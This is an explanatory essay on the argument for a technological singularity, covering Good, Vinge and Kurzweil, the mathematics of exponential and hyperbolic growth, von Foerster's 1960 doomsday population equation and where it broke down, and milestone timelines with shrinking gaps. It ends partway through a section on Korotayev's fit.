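# The singularity as a steep curve: human generations, model generations and the argument for runaway progress

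## What the steep-curve argument claims and the shapes a curve can take

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves too quickly for human institutions or forecasts to keep up. The popular argument for expecting one goes roughly like this. Technology has been improving faster and faster for centuries, but people do the improving, and a child takes twenty years or more to become an engineer. Machines that could design better machines would not need to wait that long. A new AI model already appears every few months, and if each model helps to build the next, the gaps should keep shrinking until a chart of progress is almost vertical.

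"Like a wall" can mean that a growth curve becomes very steep but stays finite forever, or that it reaches infinity on a date that can be calculated from its formula. Writers on the singularity have often shifted between these two meanings, and the word has been ambiguous since it was first used.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the singularity usually start with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam's brief recollection is the only record of the conversation, and it gives no date or mechanism for the singularity. Because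 it is a summary, nobody can be sure which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded, in his best-known line, that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

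Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be a poor bargain, but he thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. His argument was about what machines could do. He did not say how long each redesign would take or how much better each machine would be than its designer, and a curve can't be drawn without both quantities.

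Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a claim about timing. According to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first used the idea in print in a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, but the version that spread was *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later. In it, Vinge (1993) argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared the change to the step from natural selection to human thought. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

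The picture of a near-vertical line owes much to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose book *The Spike* first appeared in 1997, according to the SF Encyclopedia, with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. In *The Headlong Rush of Time*, the opening chapter of a later edition, Broderick explained that he preferred "Spike" to "Singularity" because of how the curve looks on a graph. He described repeated doubling, in which the step from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as long as the step from one to two, and then wrote that progress "quickly roars straight up" some time after 2030 and before 2100. These descriptions don't match, because a quantity that doubles in equal periods gets steeper without limit but never goes straight up.

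Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the word, was more careful on this point. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future in which growth rates would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" but still finite. The chapter also contains an early version of the comparison between generations. Kurzweil wrote that caution made sense for scientists when a generation of technology outlasted a human generation, but that a technological generation now lasts only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (The total is closer to fifteen thousand if the rate doubles smoothly, and twenty thousand if every decade is counted at the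 rate it reaches by its end.)

### Infinity, horizon and speed

The word "singularity" therefore has at least three meanings. In mathematics it often marks a point where a quantity becomes infinite. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and a skeptic, noted that to reach such a point, machine intelligence would have to outgrow every exponential, with a doubling time that kept shrinking and eventually hit zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect such growth.

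Hardly any proponents of the singularity expect progress to become infinite. Vinge (2005), in the lecture *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite there. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, dismissed discussions of infinity as irrelevant. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see.

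"Singularity" can also mean a horizon past which prediction fails. In a 1993 paper, Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded". Such a horizon depends on the forecasters as much as on the technology, and it does not require a steep curve, because one surprise in the right place would be enough to make prediction fail.

Very often, though, "singularity" just means extremely fast change. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to have used it this way in July 2026, when he said that the world was now in the singularity and that the transition was one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. In this sense the claim is about the growth rate, and people can disagree about how high it must be to count as a singularity and how long the change would last. Vinge's 2005 lecture distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end,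 from a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than a hundred hours.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the fullest classification of these uses in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He collected nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature, and they imply very different curves.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What happens | Growth it calls for |
|---|---|---|
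| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Exponential or super-exponential |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| D. Superintelligence | Something more intelligent than humans appears | Any growth that passes the human level |
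| E. Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer helps to foresee the future | None in particular |
| F. Phase transition | Society or intelligence takes on a new form of organisation | None in particular |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, up to a crisis | Usually super-exponential until the crisis |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | S-curve |
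| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Hyperbolic, or another curve that reaches infinity |

Sandberg saw three main clusters here: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He added that few if any people find infinite progress plausible. The inflexion point differs from the other readings because it places the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends.

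One of the models in Sandberg's survey, taken from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has no acceleration. It assumes that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below. People are poor at distinguishing between levels of ability below the human range, so for years the machines seem to make no progress. Then the machines enter the narrow human range, where people notice every difference, and soon surpass it. Steady progress can therefore take people by surprise, so surprise is weak evidence about the shape of a curve.

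### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is a type of super-exponential growth that follows the formula C/(t* − t)^n, where t is time, C and n are positive constants and t* is a fixed date. As t approaches t*, the denominator approaches zero and the quantity goes to infinity, so t* is the curve's finite-time singularity. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

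Most of these come out of one equation, which Sandberg used to sort models of knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of change, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly the quantity feeds back into its own growth. When φ = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. When φ = 1, growth is proportional to size, and so exponential. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The S-curve also includes a factor that slows growth. Its equation is X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling, and the factor K − X approaches zero as X approaches K.

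Five quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year can show how the curves differ. Growth compounds continuously, so the exponential reaches 1.65 after five years, compared with 1.61 under annual compounding.

| Shape | Formula | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.52 | 5.06 |
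| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Double exponential | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.57 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2 | 10 | infinite | no meaningful value |

After five years the exponential and the S-curve differ by less than 2%, well within the error of most measurements of technology, even though only the S-curve will level off at 10. Because the two are so hard to tell apart early on, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis can argue, in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), that every exponential describing a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. If he is right, growth starts to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, and anyone who looks only at that stretch will see no sign of the ceiling.

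The hyperbola differs in that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It takes five years to grow from 1 to 2, another two and a half to reach 4, and another one and a quarter to reach 8, so an endless series of doublings fits inside ten years. In year 11 the formula gives minus 10. No quantity of knowledge or people can be negative, and the equation must have stopped describing anything real long before then.

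Sandberg thought such models could still have value. Newton's theory of gravity also contains points where quantities become infinite, and physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying. A growth model with a finite-time singularity may fit the past well and even describe the near future. The singularity then suggests that some factor missing from the model will take over before the predicted date. That factor could be a shortage of resources, a collapse, or a change to a different kind of growth, but the equation can't be used to determine which.

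The double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, lies between the exponential and the hyperbola. Kurzweil claimed to find this pattern often, for instance in the price and performance of computers. It is super-exponential, and by year 20 it is far above the plain exponential, but it is finite on every date. A small change to an equation can determine whether its curve stays finite. Sandberg gave two equations that differ only in whether a logarithm is squared. If it starts like the quantities in the table, the squared version becomes infinite after 15.7 years, even though it stays below the double exponential for the first eleven.

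Doubling time is an easy way to compare these curves. For steady growth, it is about 70 divided by the annual percentage increase. Felten's examples are a bank account that earns 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every eighteen months, implies growth of about 60% a year. Over fifty years, it multiplies capacity roughly ten billion times. A constant doubling time means growth is exponential, a lengthening one means it is slower than exponential, and a shortening one means it is super-exponential.

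Readers can do the same test by eye on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal steps up that axis multiply the value by the same factor instead of adding the same amount, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. With time on an ordinary linear axis, an exponential becomes a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. The double exponential and the hyperbola still bend upward. A linear trend gets steadily less steep, and an S-curve is nearly straight before it flattens.

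Kurzweil's 2006 reply uses the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to show what is hard to see on such a chart. The network grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it was growing from 10 million to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but their consequences were very different. Kurzweil argued that smooth growth can still become explosive in its effects once the absolute numbers are large enough. He had made a similar point in his book with lily pads that double every few days and cover less than 1% of a lake when only seven doublings remain. This is a fair warning about exponentials, but the lilies can't keep doubling once they cover the lake.

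### The argument in four premises

No single author sets out the popular argument step by step. What follows is a reconstruction, mainly from Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

1. Technological progress has been accelerating.
2. The time that each round of improvement takes sets the pace of progress.
3. Machines that do the improving cut that time from decades to months, and then cut it further.
4. Each round keeps yielding enough improvement to drive the next.

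Therefore the curve of progress turns nearly vertical.

A "round" here means one pass through the feedback loop, in which a system helps to produce its improved successor. The generation time is how long a round takes, and the argument depends on it getting shorter. It can differ from the time between two model releases, because a company can release a new model that its predecessor did little to build.

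The closest mathematical version of this argument is a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which Sandberg summarised. Solomonoff imagined a research community made up of a fixed number of human computer scientists plus as many machine equivalents as money could buy. The price of computing halves repeatedly, and the time each halving takes is inversely proportional to the size of the community, so doubling the number of researchers halves the wait. Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, who bring the next halving sooner. Suppose that the price halves every four years at the start, and that the yearly budget is enough, at starting prices, to add machines equal to the entire human community. The model then reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over twenty-one,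 which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

The result depends heavily on the rule that twice as many researchers means half the wait. Solomonoff assumed that this rule holds however advanced computing becomes, so the thousandth improvement is no harder to find than the first. This is a strong form of the premise about yields, and Good's argument also depends on some version of it. Suppose a machine could design a slightly better machine, which could in turn design one that was only very slightly better. The first machine would satisfy Good's definition, but the improvements might never amount to an explosion.

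Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen. In 1993 he imagined hardware performance levelling off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. By 2005 he had proposed a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, every tenfold gain in hardware power adds the same fixed amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in the power of chips produces linear growth in what they can do.

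The premise about past acceleration is somewhat separate from the other three, because Good's argument does not use it. An explosion would depend on whether machines could redesign themselves quickly and profitably, regardless of whether progress had been flat or accelerating for centuries before. Sandberg therefore doubted that historical data could support or refute the intelligence explosion. History can still show whether growth faster than any exponential occurs at all.

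Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments below the article. He wrote that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of it had grown faster than that over a longer span, and that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He did not expect growth rates to rise for ever, because resources and discoveries must run out eventually, but he asked whether growth could still reach 10% a year, or 100%. An economy growing at 100% a year doubles annually and stays finite on every date, but Christiano expected that most people would call a large enough rise in growth rates a singularity anyway.

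## World population and output as evidence of accelerating growth

Christiano took examples from population and output because they are the only broad measures of human progress with figures or educated guesses going back thousands of years. The first premise of the popular argument is that technology has been accelerating for most of history. If that is true, growth in both population and output should have sped up over that time.

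World population data show accelerating growth, up to a point. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students found that population estimates covering two thousand years lay close to a hyperbola, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population was about 8.3 billion when that date passed.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day. They left out any figure that looked like a copy of another, so that no estimate would count twice. Then they used least squares, the standard method for finding the curve with the smallest total squared error, and got

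N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^n, with its finite-time singularity t* at 2026.87. The typical gap between an estimate and the curve was about 7%.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. With a hundred years left there should be roughly 1.8 billion people, with fifty 3.6 billion, and with ten 18 billion.

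The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the paper gives an error of 5.50 years in either direction, so the fit can't identify the month, let alone the day. The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

People have argued ever since about how much of the rest was a joke. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes von Foerster as a trained magician who never broke character about the paper in public. He and his co-authors originally planned to have humanity choke to death, then settled on a funnier line about our great-great-grandchildren: "They will be squeezed to death." Von Foerster himself wrote a withering reply to a letter about the paper, and learned only at the last minute that the letter was a joke. In *Prediction misses the point of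 von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and says it had two aims. It was meant to show how hopeless it is to assume that a fixed model will go on holding, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

Von Foerster and colleagues also made a serious claim that the trend had been stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is an odd way to measure the extrapolation, because population on this curve doubles infinitely many times in those sixty-odd years, after doubling fewer than five times in the previous two thousand.

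The predicted date also depends on the exponent. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted data up to 2000 using three singularity dates. According to Yakovenko, the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and the differences were too small to rule out a simple hyperbola. The web page *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, describes a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 as a reasonably nice fit too. The margin of five and a half years was therefore too narrow. It allowed for scatter in the data but not for the chance that growth would stop following the formula.

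### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions that grow until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

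The economist Michael Kremer later replaced the coalitions with a mechanism based on ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from the fact that technology is "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. If a farmer designs a better plough, every farmer who learns of the design can use it. If each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology at twice the rate.

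Kremer combined this with an assumption from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that food supply limits population. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which allowed more children to survive until population growth had used up the gain. Living standards barely moved, but population rose in step with technology. A larger population therefore produced more ideas, which in turn allowed the population to grow further. If both effects hold, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

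The hyperbola follows in a few lines. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, then

N′/N = N/C, and so N′ = N²/C

where N′ is the number of people added per year and C is a constant. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ from the previous section with φ equal to 2. Now consider 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −N′/N², which here is always −1/C. In other words, 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Calling that date t* gives N = C/(t* − t).

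The derivation also implies that a plot of 1/N against time should be a straight line, which is simple to test. The physicist Yakovenko plotted this and found an approximately straight line from 1800 to 2000. He knew of no demography paper with such a chart, although physicists routinely use the method for quantities that go to infinity.

Kremer tested the theory by checking whether growth rates had been proportional to population from one million BC to 1990, and found that they had been for most of that period. He also used a natural experiment that began when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another, for thousands of years. If more people have more ideas, the societies that started with more people should have pulled ahead, and they did. By the time European ships arrived, Eurasia and Africa were furthest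 ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania.

The natural experiment is better evidence than another curve fitted to world totals, because it compares separate populations over the same period. But it has only a handful of cases, and the places differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population. The assumption that everyone is equally inventive is also hard to defend in detail. Ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy produced far more than their share of inventions, while much larger regions produced few. Kremer's theory may still hold on average over thousands of years, which would be enough to produce the hyperbola.

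World output appears to have grown even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1973 almost perfectly with a hyperbola whose exponent is 2 instead of 1. Output is population times output per person, so if each rises like 1/(t* − t), their product has an exponent of 2.

### Where the curve broke

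The formula can now be compared with the real population up to its final year. The dates for 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion people come from *News just in* (Hart, 2026), and the other population figures are rounded estimates. The formula's values are for the middle of each year.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Annual growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
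| 1926 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 6.0% |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 42 | 23% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 479 | 268% |

For three decades after 1960, the formula's population estimates were too low. They were still better than the conventional forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which repeatedly underestimated growth, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

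Writers disagree about when the formula failed, mostly because they use different measures. The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and then fell. The formula's growth rate kept climbing and passed it in the 1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the end of that decade. The population total was initially above the formula's prediction, so it fell below only around 1993, the year given in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). A forecaster who tracked only the total would have noticed the break about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

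Population growth slowed because births fell. In 1960 women had about five children on average, and there were 32 births a year for every thousand people. By Hart's figures, women now have 2.2 children and there are 16 births per thousand. World population took 48 years to go from 2 billion to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, so the doubling time had stopped shrinking. Growth has slowed further since, and IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports the claim that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Even with fertility below replacement, the population can keep rising for decades because so many people are still young enough to have children.

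In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies populations, says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but slightly unfair to the paper, whose last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady. The paper calculates that this would require about half the birth rate of 1960, or slightly more than two children per family. The world's birth rate is now almost exactly at that level. Most countries reached it without the legislation and heavy taxes on large families that the paper listed among the possible methods, but China limited family size by law for decades and imposed heavy fines for extra children.

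The formula could not have lasted until 2026 even if families had stayed large. It predicted growth of 4% a year by 2002, a rate that few countries have ever kept up for long. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 it predicted the population would double every six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Hyperbolic growth eventually requires a population to double faster than human reproduction allows.

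The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the episode in *Science* in October 2026, under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to TechSpot's report, which links to the article, the tie between population size and growth weakened in the mid-1960s, and Kremer's association between larger populations and faster growth gets weaker when the data include United Nations figures up to 2023. Those decades are a tiny part of a million years, but they have a lot of influence on the result because they contain the largest populations ever recorded. Rocha complained that Birchenall had missed that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek, since von Foerster never expected doomsday to arrive, but the later figures bear on the theory whatever he expected. Kremer claimed proportional growth only for most of history, and the modern data show that the rule can stop holding while population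 and technology are both still growing.

The loop broke at the link from ideas to people. Technology kept improving, and the world could have fed larger families, but parents no longer had more children when their incomes rose.

### One hyperbola or a few jumps

Population growth may not have followed a single curve even before 1960. Yakovenko refitted world population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found several stages. Until about 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took nearly three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually, along a curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700, the population shifted to a much steeper hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, and it stayed close to that curve until about 2000. Yakovenko attributes the shift to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels.

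So someone who fitted the right curve in 1690 would have put doomsday eleven centuries too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. The smooth approach to 2026 seems to come partly from fitting one formula to all the data at once. Yakovenko's own forecast is another reason for caution about elegant fits. He replaced the infinity in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion people, which the usual estimate for late 2026 already slightly exceeds, although the World Bank series he used runs a little lower. Hart gives the more common projection of a peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

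In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three successive exponential "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the doubling time stays roughly constant, at about 200,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. Growth accelerates only when a new mode takes over, and each new mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before it. Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that another mode could appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

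Hanson's growth modes and von Foerster's hyperbola can look alike on a chart of all of history, but they lead to different expectations. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up all the time, and the date of the singularity follows from the trend. With growth modes, a long stretch of steady growth is normal, and the trend gives little sign of the next jump. The steady growth of the past sixty years fits Hanson's account better. However, his account rests on only two jumps, one to farming and one to industry, which is little evidence for predicting when a third will come or how large it will be.

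In 2020, David Roodman of the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to improve the hyperbolic model by adding randomness. In his version, the growth rate of output is proportional to y^B, where y is output and B measures the strength of the feedback, and random shocks push growth above or below that rate. Growth is exponential apart from the shocks when B is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to output when B is 1, as in Kremer's theory. Roodman estimated B from the data and got a value between 0 and 1, which is still enough to produce a singularity. Because the shocks differ each time the model is run, it produces a range of possible futures, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

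Roodman did not think that output could really become infinite. The random version of the model is useful because it shows how much deviation from the trend to expect. Sixty years of steady growth contradict a plain hyperbola, but in Roodman's model they might be a run of bad luck within an accelerating trend. This makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute, because many more decades of ordinary growth would only make its median date for infinite output later.

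Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, objected in the same year that the data can't support any of this. He rejected the claim that, until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He argued that the early figures are too poor to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or came in a few jumps, such as the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Roodman, commenting on a draft, thought Garfinkel had defined the claim too precisely. A test of strict proportionality checks only whether B = 1, but any value above 0 still makes growth speed up as output rises, all the way to a singularity.

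Roodman is right about the algebra, but Garfinkel's complaint about the data applies to every value of B. TechSpot describes the early population figures as estimates based on limited archaeological evidence and assumptions about technology, land use and population density. If a historian estimates an ancient population partly from the technology of the time, the estimate already contains part of Kremer's theory and can't be independent evidence for it. The uncertainty is also large compared with the differences between the models. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for AD 1, while most modern estimates are at least 170 million and some are over 300 million.

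Even so, growth did accelerate. By Yakovenko's fit, population grew by about 0.04% a year before 3000 BC, compared with about 2% in the 1960s, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could explain that difference. So Felten was too sweeping when he said that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially. The data aren't enough to determine whether growth sped up continuously or in a few steps, and only continuous acceleration would let anyone extrapolate a date for the singularity.

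### Turning money into researchers

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander used the broken loop to explain why the economy stopped accelerating as well, crediting most of the good ideas to Christiano. Over history, the time the world economy took to double had fallen along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot, which pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. The doubling time stopped falling around 1960, and Alexander wrote that the singularity had been "cancelled".

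His explanation was that technology depends on people to invent it. For thousands of years a richer world meant a larger population, and a larger population meant more inventors. Then technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, even with large families, and later people chose to have smaller families. The extra output went into higher incomes and more machines. Tractors could replace farm workers, but they "can't invent things", as Alexander observed. An economy that puts its extra output into machines instead of a larger population can keep growing, but it loses the feedback that made growth speed up.

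Alexander noticed that the number of researchers did not level off in 1960. A growing share of the population has gone into research since then, so if researchers drive growth, growth should have continued to accelerate for a while. His explanation was that the easiest discoveries had already been made and new ones were getting harder. This is plausible, but it means that the link from people to ideas had weakened too, and a new supply of researchers would not by itself restore it.

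Alexander then suggested that AI could supply the missing researchers. Rich societies today have no reliable way to turn money into more people, and can only send more of the existing ones to college. If AI systems could do research, money would buy computers to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would bring in more money. These researchers would not take twenty years to raise, and they would not have to be much smarter than people, because the argument depends on their number.

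The loop works only if the computing power devoted to research grows along with the money, and the discoveries keep bringing in enough money to buy the next round of machines. If so, Alexander argued, hyperbolic growth could resume. He assumed that some other bottleneck would eventually stop it, but thought that things could get very strange before then.

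## Timelines of milestones with shrinking gaps

Estimates of population and output are guesswork beyond a few thousand years ago, but Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration goes back ten billion years because it needs only dates. A writer lists turning points, from the first stars to the computer, measures the time from each one to the next, and plots that gap against how long ago the event happened. The gaps get much shorter towards the present. In the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts, about 6,100 years separate farming from the wheel and writing, 314 separate the printing press from the Industrial Revolution, and 45 separate the transistor from the internet.

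The shape of the curve in such a chart comes entirely from which events the writer picks and which he groups into one, not from any measurement of what technology can do.

### Kurzweil's countdown

*The Singularity Is Near* has several versions of this chart, including one called "Countdown to Singularity". Kurzweil calls the events paradigm shifts. In one version they include the first cells with a nucleus, apes that walked upright, the fall of Rome and the car. Another version pools fifteen lists, among them Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and a timeline from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Kurzweil drew all the data from two of Modis's own articles, according to *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006).

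For Kurzweil, the chart illustrates the "law of accelerating returns" he proposed in 1999. According to this law, biological and technological evolution speed up exponentially because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, presents a small model of this process. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is double exponential growth.

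No single technology follows the law for long. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve, but argues that when it nears its ceiling a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. A chain of S-curves can add up to a steady exponential, provided each successor arrives on time and has a high enough ceiling, and the law assumes both conditions will be met. The online *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that he cherry-picked his examples, because his book leaves out plenty of technologies that haven't followed the law.

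Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that chains of S-curves fit inside larger S-curves, which level off too. For instance, the discovery of the stable chemical elements came in four waves over three centuries. He concluded that shrinking gaps can be a sign of exhaustion. If versions of a product replace each other three times as fast as before, the technology behind them may be about 87% used up. Modis applied this rule to Microsoft Windows, whose versions were then coming faster, and expected the series to end by the late 2020s. Instead, Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than any version before it. The rule did badly on this example, but fast turnover can still have more than one cause.

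Shrinking gaps don't necessarily lead to a singularity either. Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, then seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess kept halving the interval, to 3.5 years, then 1.75. After fifteen steps, less than thirty years in, a century's worth of change would take about eight hours. Bess called this absurd and attributed it to exponential growth.

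If progress is exponential, with its rate doubling every decade as Kurzweil estimated, successive equal portions of it take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. Each gap is shorter than the last, but by a smaller fraction each time, and the gaps add up to an unlimited number of years. If they instead kept shrinking by a fixed fraction, as in Bess's series, infinitely many would fit before a definite date.

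### A hyperbola through the dates

The gaps in the milestone lists shrink by a roughly fixed fraction. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov noticed this in 2003 in a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" that runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He divided one by each gap to get the number of revolutions per year. Each gap was about 2.67 times as long as the next, and the sequence converged on the year 2004.

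Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, later fitted the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^n to the number of milestones per year in Panov's list and in the Modis list that Kurzweil had used. The Modis list gave C = 2.054, n = 1.003 and a singularity (t*) in 2029. Panov's gave C = 1.886, n = 1.01 and a singularity in 2027. Both curves accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, because Kurzweil's book explains a mathematical singularity, with a drawing of a hyperbola, a few pages after the milestone charts.

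With n close to 1 and C close to 2, each gap takes up about half the time left before the singularity. The table compares some gaps in the Modis list with those from Korotayev's formula.

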